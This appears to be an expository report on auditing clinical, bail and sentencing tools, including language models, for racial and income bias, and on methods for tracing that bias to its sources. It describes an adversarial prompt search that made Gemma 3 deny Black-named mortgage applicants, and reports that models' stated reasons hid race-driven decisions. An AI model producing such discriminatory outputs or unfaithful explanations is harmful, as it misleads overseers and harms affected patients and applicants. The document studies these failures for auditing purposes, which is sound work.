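The score did not use race. It predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' costs averaged $1,801 less per year than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system. Black patients therefore tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the score as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

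A paired test that swapped the patient's race would have found no bias, because race was not an input to the score. Counting who got help would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, which looks like favourable treatment if one ignores how ill they were.

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Ragnedda and Ruiu instead present the figure as the effect of replacing cost with a better measure of need, but the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real score can only estimate in advance.

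When the researchers trained new scores on the hospital's data, none brought Black patients' share of the highest-risk group close to 46.5%. Their share was 14.1% under a score that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where a target that combined health with cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at the same score.

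### Outcomes that nobody observes

Obermeyer and colleagues could check patients' health regardless of their scores. In bail cases, many of the outcomes can't be observed because of the judge's decision. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in medicine. If a triage tool sends a patient home without a scan, the patient may never get the diagnosis that would prove the tool wrong.

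Looking only at released defendants does not solve the problem. If a judge releases only the safest Black defendants but most white defendants, the released Black defendants will reoffend less often than the released white defendants, whatever the two groups were like beforehand.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with this by randomising whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The trial covered 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Suppose a similar trial had 1,000 cases in each arm. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people without bail, of whom 480 commit no new crime. With it, the judge releases 650, of whom 510 commit no new crime. Because cases are assigned at random, each arm should contain about the same number of people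 who would commit no new crime if released. The score therefore spared about 30 of them an unnecessary bail demand, but it also led to the release of 20 more people who committed a new crime. The trial can show this difference between the arms even though the total number of mistakes in each remains unknown.

In interim results from the trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, and the researchers found no significant change in the judge's mistakes, either overall or for white or non-white defendants separately.

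They also gave the facts behind the score to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose bail or release. Its answers did not affect any defendant's case, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its errors. Even so, Llama 3 would clearly have demanded unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, both overall and in every race and sex subgroup. This is a rare test of a language model against what real defendants later did. It is evidence of severity more than of racial bias, because it compared the model with the judge rather than comparing groups of defendants. The model is also old, and it received only a short list of facts instead of a case file.

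### Language models on real care records

Auditing a deployed language model in the same way would require knowing what it wrote about real people, what staff then did, and how each group fared. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for a legal or clinical tool. The closest published work tests models on real records, but outside the systems where the models are used.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used notes that social workers in a London borough had written about 617 older people. A model made a male and a female version of each note, and four models, including the then fairly new Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, summarised both. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men. It also called men's histories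 or needs "complex" more often, and more often wrote that women managed "despite" their limitations. In one pair of summaries, the male version listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the female version mentioned "subsequent health complications".

A check found only 18 diagnoses across all the summaries that were absent from the original notes, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men. A social worker who relied on the summary would have to open the full record to notice the omission.

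The statistics for the broad themes are less certain because each model summarised every note at six lengths, and the test treated the words in all six summaries as independent. The findings about individual words are more reliable because Rickman also required them to pass a test that allowed for repeated summaries of the same note. Both models were small versions from 2024. No social worker used the summaries to allocate care, so it is unknown whether women would have received less. The good result for Llama 3 may not apply to other material, as Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in the model when it summarised text from Wikipedia.

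### Teams of models

Some clinical systems have several copies of a model discuss each case before giving one answer. Developers hope that discussion will correct mistakes made by individual copies. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether it also corrects their bias.

They wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency cases from a database of hospital records, and made versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model each triaged the patient on a scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The copies then read some of their colleagues' answers and revised their own, twice, before a final request to the model produced the team's decision. The researchers tried five models, all of which anyone can download, with four arrangements of who reads whom:

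- everyone reads everyone else
- each copy reads its two neighbours in a ring
- each copy reads only the one before it in a chain
- one copy acts as a hub, which reads all the others, while they read only the hub

On average, all 20 combinations gave Black patients more urgent triage than white patients, as the models had before any discussion. The average gaps were small, from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. For example, one Llama team gave the Black and white versions of a case different levels in 14 of 360 pairs, always rating the Black patient as more urgent, for an average gap of 0.039 of a level. The 360 pairs are the same 120 cases run three times, so as few as five patients could account for all 14 differences. The teams' decisions differed from the hospital's recorded triage levels by 0.71 to 1.01 levels on average, more than ten times the largest racial gap.

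The direction of the gap is still well supported. Across 60 runs, the gap went towards Black patients in 57 and was exactly zero in the other three. Teams that mixed the five models had a gap of 0.017 of a level in the same direction. However, every combination used the same 120 cases, so the 20 results are not independent.

Wang and colleagues also report that every model has at least one arrangement that preserves or enlarges its original gap, but the evidence for real enlargement is weak. The copies give their first answers before reading each other's, so the arrangement cannot affect those answers. Yet the gap in Mistral's first answers ranged from 0.022 in the ring to 0.086 in the chain. Chance evidently changes the gap at least as much as discussion does, so a hospital could not use these results to choose the fairest arrangement.

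Instructions to be fair did not remove the gap. The researchers told the model making the final decision to ignore demographics, and separately removed the patient's race from the text it read. Neither change moved any gap by more than about 0.02, because the copies' triage levels already reflected the patient's race. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Perhaps the warning drew attention to race, much as naming the dialect increased the bias against it in the experiments with tweets.

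The researchers call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable by itself. An ordinary paired test will catch the problem if the auditor runs the whole team of models and compares its final decisions, rather than testing the models one at a time.

Their proposed repair gives the five copies different versions of the same patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and with no race stated. When all the copies could read one another's output, the gap between the copies given the Black and white patients was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary team's decisions. In the chain, where the five views are never combined during the discussion, the repair widened the gap in three of the five models.

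These percentages measure disagreement inside the team. The final decision has no racial gap to measure, because the team receives the same five versions whatever the patient's actual race. Deleting race from every copy also brings the gap to zero by design, with about the same accuracy and much less effort. Wang and colleagues argue that their method could still help when a record hints at race without stating it, but their experiments varied only the stated label. Neither method suits a medically relevant attribute, such as the sex of a patient with abdominal pain.

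### What human reviewers do with the output

A doctor who approves the team's decision sees only one version of the patient, and the models' explanations would do little to reveal bias. Wang and colleagues had the copies of two models write down their reasons. They collected 1,983 explanations from cases in which the Black and white versions of a patient ended with different triage levels, and none mentioned race.

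Reviewers can correct a biased score if they notice something it leaves out, but doctors did little to correct one at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The doctors received information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile, could see their records, and considered whether to enrol them in the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference that the researchers' test could not distinguish from chance. It would have been 29.2% if the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

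Reviewers can also introduce a disparity. Virginia uses a risk score to steer low-risk drug and property offenders towards alternatives to jail, such as probation. *Assessing Risk* notes that the state publishes the instrument and does not rely on proprietary software. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in the state. The recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. The gap between men and women shrank. But judges rejected recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black offenders, who received alternatives 6% less often than similar white offenders and whose jail terms were about a month longer.

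The study's lead researcher also concluded that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose jail instead. This comparison by itself is weak evidence, because judges may have jailed some people because they saw a danger that the score had missed.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reached a less favourable conclusion about risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations, and the researchers detected no fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. Both sets of findings could be right if judges jailed fewer low-risk offenders and more of the others. Until someone reconciles them, the claim that the score reduced jail time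 overall is doubtful. The overall result does not contradict the separate finding of a racial pattern in judges' refusals.

That pattern need not mean that individual judges treat Black defendants worse. Albright (2023) found that lenient bail recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others. If judges in mostly white counties accepted lenient advice and judges in mostly Black counties ignored it, the advice would help white defendants more, even if every judge treated all defendants in their own court alike. An auditor would have to compare defendants who faced the same judge to tell this apart from prejudice.

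Some reviewers hardly use the tool. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing risk instrument in 2020, despite public criticism that it would worsen racial bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) concludes from interviews with judges and other officials that judges overwhelmingly ignore the instrument. An audit of the instrument alone would have little bearing on defendants whose judges never looked at the score, however much or little bias it found.

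## Tracing bias to its sources

An audit can establish that a tool treats two groups differently without showing why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can rewrite its own instructions to a model in an afternoon if they are causing the bias, but if the bias comes from the web text the developer first trained the model on, the hospital can only compensate for it or choose another model.

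### Seven places a bias can enter

A bias can enter during pretraining (the initial training on general text), fine-tuning or the later training on human preferences. It can also come from what the operator adds, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) or a search step that fetches documents for the model. Some tests need only black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), while others need white-box access (inspecting the model's weights and internal activity).

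| Source | Result that would implicate it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The gap exists before fine-tuning, and shrinks when the developer retrains without the suspect text | Early versions of the model, the text, and the computing power to retrain |
| Fine-tuning examples | The gap appears or grows during fine-tuning | The versions before and after, plus the examples |
| Preference ratings | The gap appears or grows during preference training | The versions before and after, plus the ratings |
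| System prompt | The gap changes when the auditor rewrites the prompt | Black-box access, with permission to change the prompt |
| Retrieved documents | The gap disappears when both versions of a case get the same documents | Control of the search step |
| Choice of target | The tool predicts its target equally well for both groups, but not what they need | The definition of the target, plus outcome records |
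| Case file | The gap shrinks when the auditor puts loaded wording into neutral terms | Black-box access, plus the files |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to check, and it can have a large effect on bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen real résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less in interview rates. Adding Meta's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap in one of them, Mistral Small 24B, to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language in Meta's description, but when they deleted it and tested three commercial models, the bias was about as large as before. So an auditor can show that a prompt affects bias without knowing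 which part is responsible.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had one language model search for prompts that would make another, Gemma 3, turn down mortgage applicants with Black names. The most effective prompt told the model to favour applicants whose overall presentation, including name and region, resembled that of successful past borrowers. It did not mention race. With this prompt, Gemma 3 approved 37.6% of applications with white names and 10.0% of the same applications with Black names. With an ordinary prompt, it had approved about 27% of each.

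Auditors need to modify the paired test when the tool retrieves documents. If the tool searches separately for each version of a case, the word "Black" may bring up different articles, and the model may be responding to those articles. The auditor can run each pair once with the documents each version brings up and once with the same documents for both. Workflows built around retrieval may also reduce some explicit racial bias in diagnosis, as Xing and Gouliev (2026) suggest in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* after testing five models.

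The usual paired test can miss bias that is already in the case file. If a clinician wrote that a patient "claims" to be in pain, the word appears in both versions, so swapping the patient's race does not reveal its effect. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) varied the amount of stigmatising language in notes on four conditions, including sickle cell disease and obesity, and compared nine models' decisions on these notes with their decisions on neutral ones. It also tested having the models rewrite the notes in neutral language before deciding. Young and Matthews describe a dose-response pattern in research of this kind, with more stigmatising wording leading to less aggressive care. If clinicians use such wording more often about one group, a model may treat that group worse even if race itself has no effect on its decisions.

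The hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness is the standard example of a badly chosen target. Developers of language models can make a similar mistake by fine-tuning on clinicians' past decisions, which teaches the model to predict those decisions rather than the patient's need.

An auditor who has the fine-tuning examples can check them before training. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for attributes in a dataset that could bias a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that clinical specialty was the highest-risk attribute in a set of health-record texts, ranking above the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An audit that checked only protected attributes would have missed this risk.

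### Counting associations in the training text

If a body of text often mentions a disease near the name of one group, a model trained on it may learn to link the two. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, tested this with the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and with the Pythia and Mamba models, whose developers trained them on nothing else. The method has four steps:

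1. Physicians list the words for each of 89 diseases and for each racial and gender group.
2. A program counts how often a disease word appears within 250 tokens of a group word.
3. Each model computes how probable it finds sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", which gives a ranking of the groups for every disease.
4. The researchers compare the rankings from the text, the model and US health surveys using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

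White was the most frequently mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The researchers found usable survey rates for only 15 diseases, and Indigenous people often had the highest rate among those. The models' rankings had a tau near zero with the real rates. They usually agreed somewhat better with the text, especially for gender, though even for gender the models often put a different group first. None of the other public models in the study, which are all now old and come from families such as Llama and Mistral, had a tau above 0.35 with the real rates.

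Part of this mismatch comes from the method. The survey figures are rates per 10,000 people, while the counts depend on how often a text mentions each group. Most Americans with diabetes are white even though the rate is higher among Indigenous people, so an accurate text could mention white patients most often. The test sentence has the same problem, since "patients are usually white" can be true of a disease that is rarer among white people. The program also could not distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells".

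Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for how common each word is:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of passages that contain both words, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the shares that contain each word. Suppose that, in a million passages, "diabetes" appears in 10,000, "white" in 100,000 and "Indigenous" in 2,000. By chance, "diabetes" would appear with "white" in 1,000 passages and with "Indigenous" in 20. If the actual counts are 1,000 and 60, the PMI is zero for "white" and log 3 for "Indigenous", although the raw count for "white" is far higher.

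*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". It used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure which adjective the training text links more strongly with Italy, and compared this with which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. After adjustment for word frequency and sentence length, the two measures were positively correlated on both of the study's sets of sentences. The correlation was absent before training and present from about the 2,000th training step onward.

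That timing is good evidence that models pick up associations from text, but it doesn't identify the passages responsible. For example, articles about sickle cell disease often mention Black patients, but they also discuss emergency visits, opioids and disputes over pain. A model could learn to treat these patients' requests for opioids as suspect from any of that material, and a count of race words near disease names would not show which.

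### Comparing the model before and after each stage

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An auditor can run the same test on each one to see when the gap appears. Yahia and colleagues did this with 92 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes its models' training data. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, and changed little in later stages.

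Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to act during pretraining instead of relying on later training. That goes further than their evidence, which covers a model's preferences between sentences, not its decisions about people. Fine-tuning can evidently worsen one bias in a model's decisions while removing another. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested a newer OLMo model on hiring decisions and found that age bias worsened by about 5% during fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. The base model, which had only been pretrained, slightly favored Black applicants, but that advantage had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning.

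Knowing the training stage at which a bias appears does not identify the data responsible, but comparing two versions of a model can narrow it down. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a non-demographic bias towards harmless options. In the chat version of OLMo 3.1, the bias rose sharply during preference training. A related model built for step-by-step reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring it. The chat model's preference data compared the quality of chat replies, while the reasoning model's data compared solutions to reasoning tasks, so the chat comparisons are the likely cause.

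A base model may also be unable to do the task. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the base version of Gemma 3 approved every mortgage application regardless of credit risk. A model that approves everyone has no racial gap, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning created any later gap. Before comparing gaps, the auditor should check that each version responds sensibly to relevant facts, such as a credit score or a broken bone. Comparing the odds of the two answers also helps, as in the earlier test with professors and nurses.

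### Retraining with data removed

Retraining tests the effect of data most directly. The developer trains the model twice with the same settings, once with the suspect material and once without it, and compares the gaps. Yahia and colleagues analysed 25 models of one billion weights each that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both sets of sentences, but shifted the race scores in opposite directions on the two sets.

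Chance may explain some of these changes. Two training runs on identical data give different models if they start from different random numbers. Across ten such runs of a smaller model, the overall score on one set of sentences varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. In the data-removal experiment, the physical appearance score went up whichever source the developers left out. It is more likely that the single model trained on all the sources happened to score low than that every source was holding the score down. A convincing experiment would need several runs with the suspect data and several without.

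Replacing web text with medical text does not reliably reduce bias. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduced a healthcare collection of 89 billion tokens and compared models trained on it with models trained on general web text. The healthcare models overprescribed opioids to some ethnic groups, including American Indian patients, and underprescribed them to older people. The web-trained models showed a different pattern.

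Retraining a large model for every suspect source is far too expensive. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much more practical because it uses far less data. The developer can shuffle the demographic labels among the examples instead of deleting any, which breaks the link between group and treatment while keeping all the clinical content.

### Estimating the influence of each example

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output, without retraining. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, are the classic method. Let *f* be a measure of the bias, such as the difference between two groups in the log odds of a scan. If the developer removed one example *z* from *n* training examples and retrained, *f* would change by approximately

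Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The loss *L*(*z*) measures the model's error on the example. Its gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), lists how fast that error changes as each weight increases, so it describes how the example influences the weights. The gradient ∇*f* lists how fast the bias changes with each weight. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Where it curves sharply, even a small shift in the weights would considerably raise the average loss on the other examples, so removing one example moves the weights very little. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for this.

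The formula can be illustrated with a model whose single weight is the predicted probability of a scan, learned from ten patients, four of whom had one. With a loss of half the squared error, the weight that minimizes the loss is 0.4 and *H* is 1. For a patient who had no scan, the gradient of the loss is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. If *f* is the weight, the formula predicts that removing this patient would raise the weight by 0.4/10, to 0.44. Retraining without the patient gives four scans among nine patients, or 0.444.

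The estimate is much rougher for a language model. A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023, searching only part of the training data. They found that a passage's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from those in the query.

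Researchers test such methods on cases where they know the answer. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a faster attribution method, fine-tuned a model on a set of abstracts and identified facts that the model got right only after this training. A good method should find the abstracts that state those facts. Bias is harder to trace because it may come from a slight skew across a million documents, each with negligible influence.

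### Matching the output to the training text

Exact-match tracing is simpler and faster. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for OLMo models, searches all the training data behind an answer, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps:

1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest words, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
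3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the software sorts every starting point in the data alphabetically beforehand. It took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer on 98 real conversations. A language model graded the results and gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82 out of 3.

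OLMoTrace's creators warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that, on programs with renamed variables, exact matching did much worse than a rival method for passages longer than 15 tokens. A more basic problem for many bias audits is that a short answer such as "no scan" appears in countless documents, none of which explains why the model answered differently for a richer patient. OLMoTrace is more useful when the model's explanation contains a distinctive false claim, such as a myth about Black patients' skin.

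### Reading and altering internal features

As a model processes a case, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with white-box access can check whether these encode a patient's race, and alter them to see whether the decision changes. Both steps are necessary because a model may encode a detail without using it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used it on OLMo-7B-Instruct. When the model invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the activations for the last word from one middle layer, and inserted them where the model was processing the name of the disease. At twice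 their normal strength, the copied activations made every invented patient a man. Race was harder to change. The best results required altering several neighbouring layers at once, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as thousands of features, only a few active at a time, in the hope that each corresponds to a recognisable idea. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied this method to two Gemma 2 models reading hospital discharge summaries. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to the words "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. When they amplified it, the share of patients the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage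 points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

Amplifying a feature shows what it can do when it is unnaturally strong, but switching it off is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black before the researchers switched the feature off and 46% afterwards. But on realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a disease from hospital notes, switching off seven to nine race-related features made little or no difference. The largest improvement reduced a racial gap of 0.51, measured in the model's internal scores, by only 0.05. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tasks.

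The models may encode race across features that nobody switched off. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three other models and found race-related neurons that respond to countries, surnames and colonial history as well as group names. Reversing the effect of selected neurons changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place.

Tripathy and Buckmann found a strong internal signal in Gemma 3 but almost no gap in its decisions. With an ordinary prompt, the model gave different decisions in only 22 of 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, and 12 of those favoured the white name. But the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two versions grew through almost all the layers. When the researchers multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to a middle layer, nearly all of 32 approved applications with white names became denials.

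The researchers conclude that testing outputs is not enough, but the effect of a push 40 times the natural difference is weak evidence about ordinary use. As a control, they used differences between names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, so the same multiplier would have given a weaker push. The biased prompts they found are more worrying, because an operator could write something similar by accident.

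Removing a demographic direction is a more systematic alteration. Karvonen and Marks took these steps at every layer:

1. They averaged the activations for each of two groups, using a set of artificial cases.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction *u*.
3. They found where each group's average lies along *u*, and took the midpoint, *b*.
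4. Whenever the model processed a new case, they moved its activations *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction *u*. If the averages for men and women lie at 6 and 2, every case moves to the midpoint, 4, and its components at right angles to *u* stay the same. The researchers did this for race and sex together.

The gaps in interview rates, which had reached 11 percentage points, fell below 2.5 in every test and usually below 1. The method also reduced bias that arose when the models inferred race from attendance at a historically Black college, although the artificial cases had not included colleges. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

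This result is much better than Ahsan and Wallace's, perhaps because Karvonen and Marks altered every layer and did not have to find the right individual features. The tasks also differed. Racial signals can be removed from a résumé without losing anything relevant to the job, but race and sex in a clinical note may overlap with medical information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing an attribute does not guarantee fairness, partly because of such overlap.

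Removing any direction may also reduce accuracy somewhat. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of medical image models, controls for this by shuffling age and sex among the patients 100 times and removing the meaningless directions that result. If removing the real directions reduces accuracy more than removing the meaningless ones, the model was probably using demographic information or something that overlaps with it. An auditor of a language model could use the same control.

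### Whether the model's reasons reveal the bias

The reasons models give for their decisions have so far been poor evidence of bias, although asking for them is much easier. Ahsan and Wallace amplified the feature for Black patients and required the models to state the patient's race before answering and then explain their judgment. None of the explanations mentioned race as a factor. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never cited either. The triage teams that Wang and colleagues studied did not mention race either.

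Asking a model for its reasons can also change its decision. In three commercial models, Meta's company description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, then returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who turns on reasoning to find the cause of a bias may therefore make the bias disappear.

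Explanations are still worth checking because they can be biased themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medicine even when its answer stays the same. An explanation that mentions income gives the auditor a lead to test, but income may have affected the decision even if the explanation leaves it out.

### A worked example: fewer scans for low-income patients

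Suppose a hospital's tool recommends a CT scan for 60% of patients described as high-income and 50% of the same patients described as low-income. These numbers are invented, but the Mount Sinai experiment found a difference in the same direction. A vendor built the tool by fine-tuning a general model whose developer also publishes the base version. The hospital's system prompt includes the line "avoid scans when follow-up is unlikely".

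Each pair uses the same case file, and the tool retrieves no documents, so neither can explain the gap. The auditor writes a neutral prompt without the line about follow-up, then tests both prompts on the vendor's model and on the general model from which the vendor started. The gaps, in percentage points, are:

| | Hospital's prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **After the vendor's fine-tuning** | 10 | 6 |
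| **Before the vendor's fine-tuning** | 3 | 2 |

The general model has a gap of 2 points even with the neutral prompt. The hospital's prompt alone adds 1 point, and fine-tuning alone adds 4. The other 3 points of the 10-point gap arise only when the two are combined. Perhaps the model learned from the fine-tuning examples to associate poverty with missed appointments, and the prompt increased the effect of that association on its output. If the auditor had tested only the vendor's model, the prompt would have appeared to cause 4 points by itself.

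Detecting such small differences requires many cases. With 1,000 pairs and about as many flips as in the earlier drug example, each gap would be uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the auditor could not tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 2. With 20,000 different cases, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.7 points.

Next, the auditor asks the vendor for its fine-tuning examples and finds that low-income patients received fewer scans than other patients with similar symptoms. To test whether this caused the bias, the vendor repeats the fine-tuning five times with the income labels shuffled and five times with the original labels. When the models are given the neutral prompt, the gap averages 2 points for those trained on shuffled labels and 6 for those trained on the original ones. The link between income and scans in the examples therefore accounts for the 4 points that fine-tuning added.

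To trace the remaining 2 points, the auditor first checks that the base version recommends scans more often for head injuries than for colds, then measures its gap. That gap is also about 2 points, so pretraining is the likely source. Finding the documents responsible would require the pretraining text and probably expensive retraining, and may not be worthwhile for a 2-point gap. The hospital can immediately cut the gap from 10 points to 6 by removing the line from its prompt, and the vendor can bring it down to about 2 by correcting its examples.

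## Auditing when the training data are undisclosed

In the CT scan example, the auditor could explain the gap because the vendor supplied its fine-tuning examples and the original developer published its base model. Outsiders rarely get that much access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights and training data of their leading models private, and developers who release weights usually withhold the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

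### What an outsider can still establish

A paired test requires no knowledge of the training data. Anyone who can send matched cases to a model can show that a particular configuration treats them differently, in which direction and by how much. But an outsider usually can't determine why training produced the gap, whether the test cases were in the training data, or which groups the data left out.

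Even a paired test can miss bias if the test cases were in the model's training data. If a model has memorised an expert's answers to a public set of cases, it may give the same answer to every version of a case, whatever the patient's race, and the auditor will find no bias. The model has no memorised answer for a new patient, so the bias could reappear.

This could have happened with the Q-Pain cases, which are public and for which the expert's answer was always to offer an opioid, but there is no evidence that it did. Young and Matthews partly guarded against it by also using their six drafted cases. These were unpublished when they ran the tests, so the exact text cannot have been in any model's training data. No racial difference survived full correction in those cases either.

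### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A membership inference test estimates whether a developer trained a model on a given text. Most versions work because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to the words of a text it has trained on. But it also assigns high probabilities to any predictable text, so a new discharge letter full of stock phrases may be mistaken for training data. Better tests correct for this by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model that did not train on the text.

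Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.5 to 0.6 for earlier tests, even on fine-tuning data, which should be easier to detect because there is less of it.

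*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer test for whether a text was used in training, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, it detected 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, compared with 17.5% for an earlier method at the same false-positive rate. However, GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and the auditor needs the base model as well as the fine-tuned one.

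The table applies these rates to 1,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data.

| | Detected | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of unflagged texts that were in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newer test** | 66 | 34 | 9 | 3.6% |
| **Earlier test** | 18 | 82 | 9 | 8.5% |
| **Guessing** | 1 | 99 | 9 | 10% |

Before any test, each text has a 10% chance of having been in the training data. If the earlier test does not flag it, the chance is still 8.5%, so a negative result is very weak evidence that the text was not in the training data.

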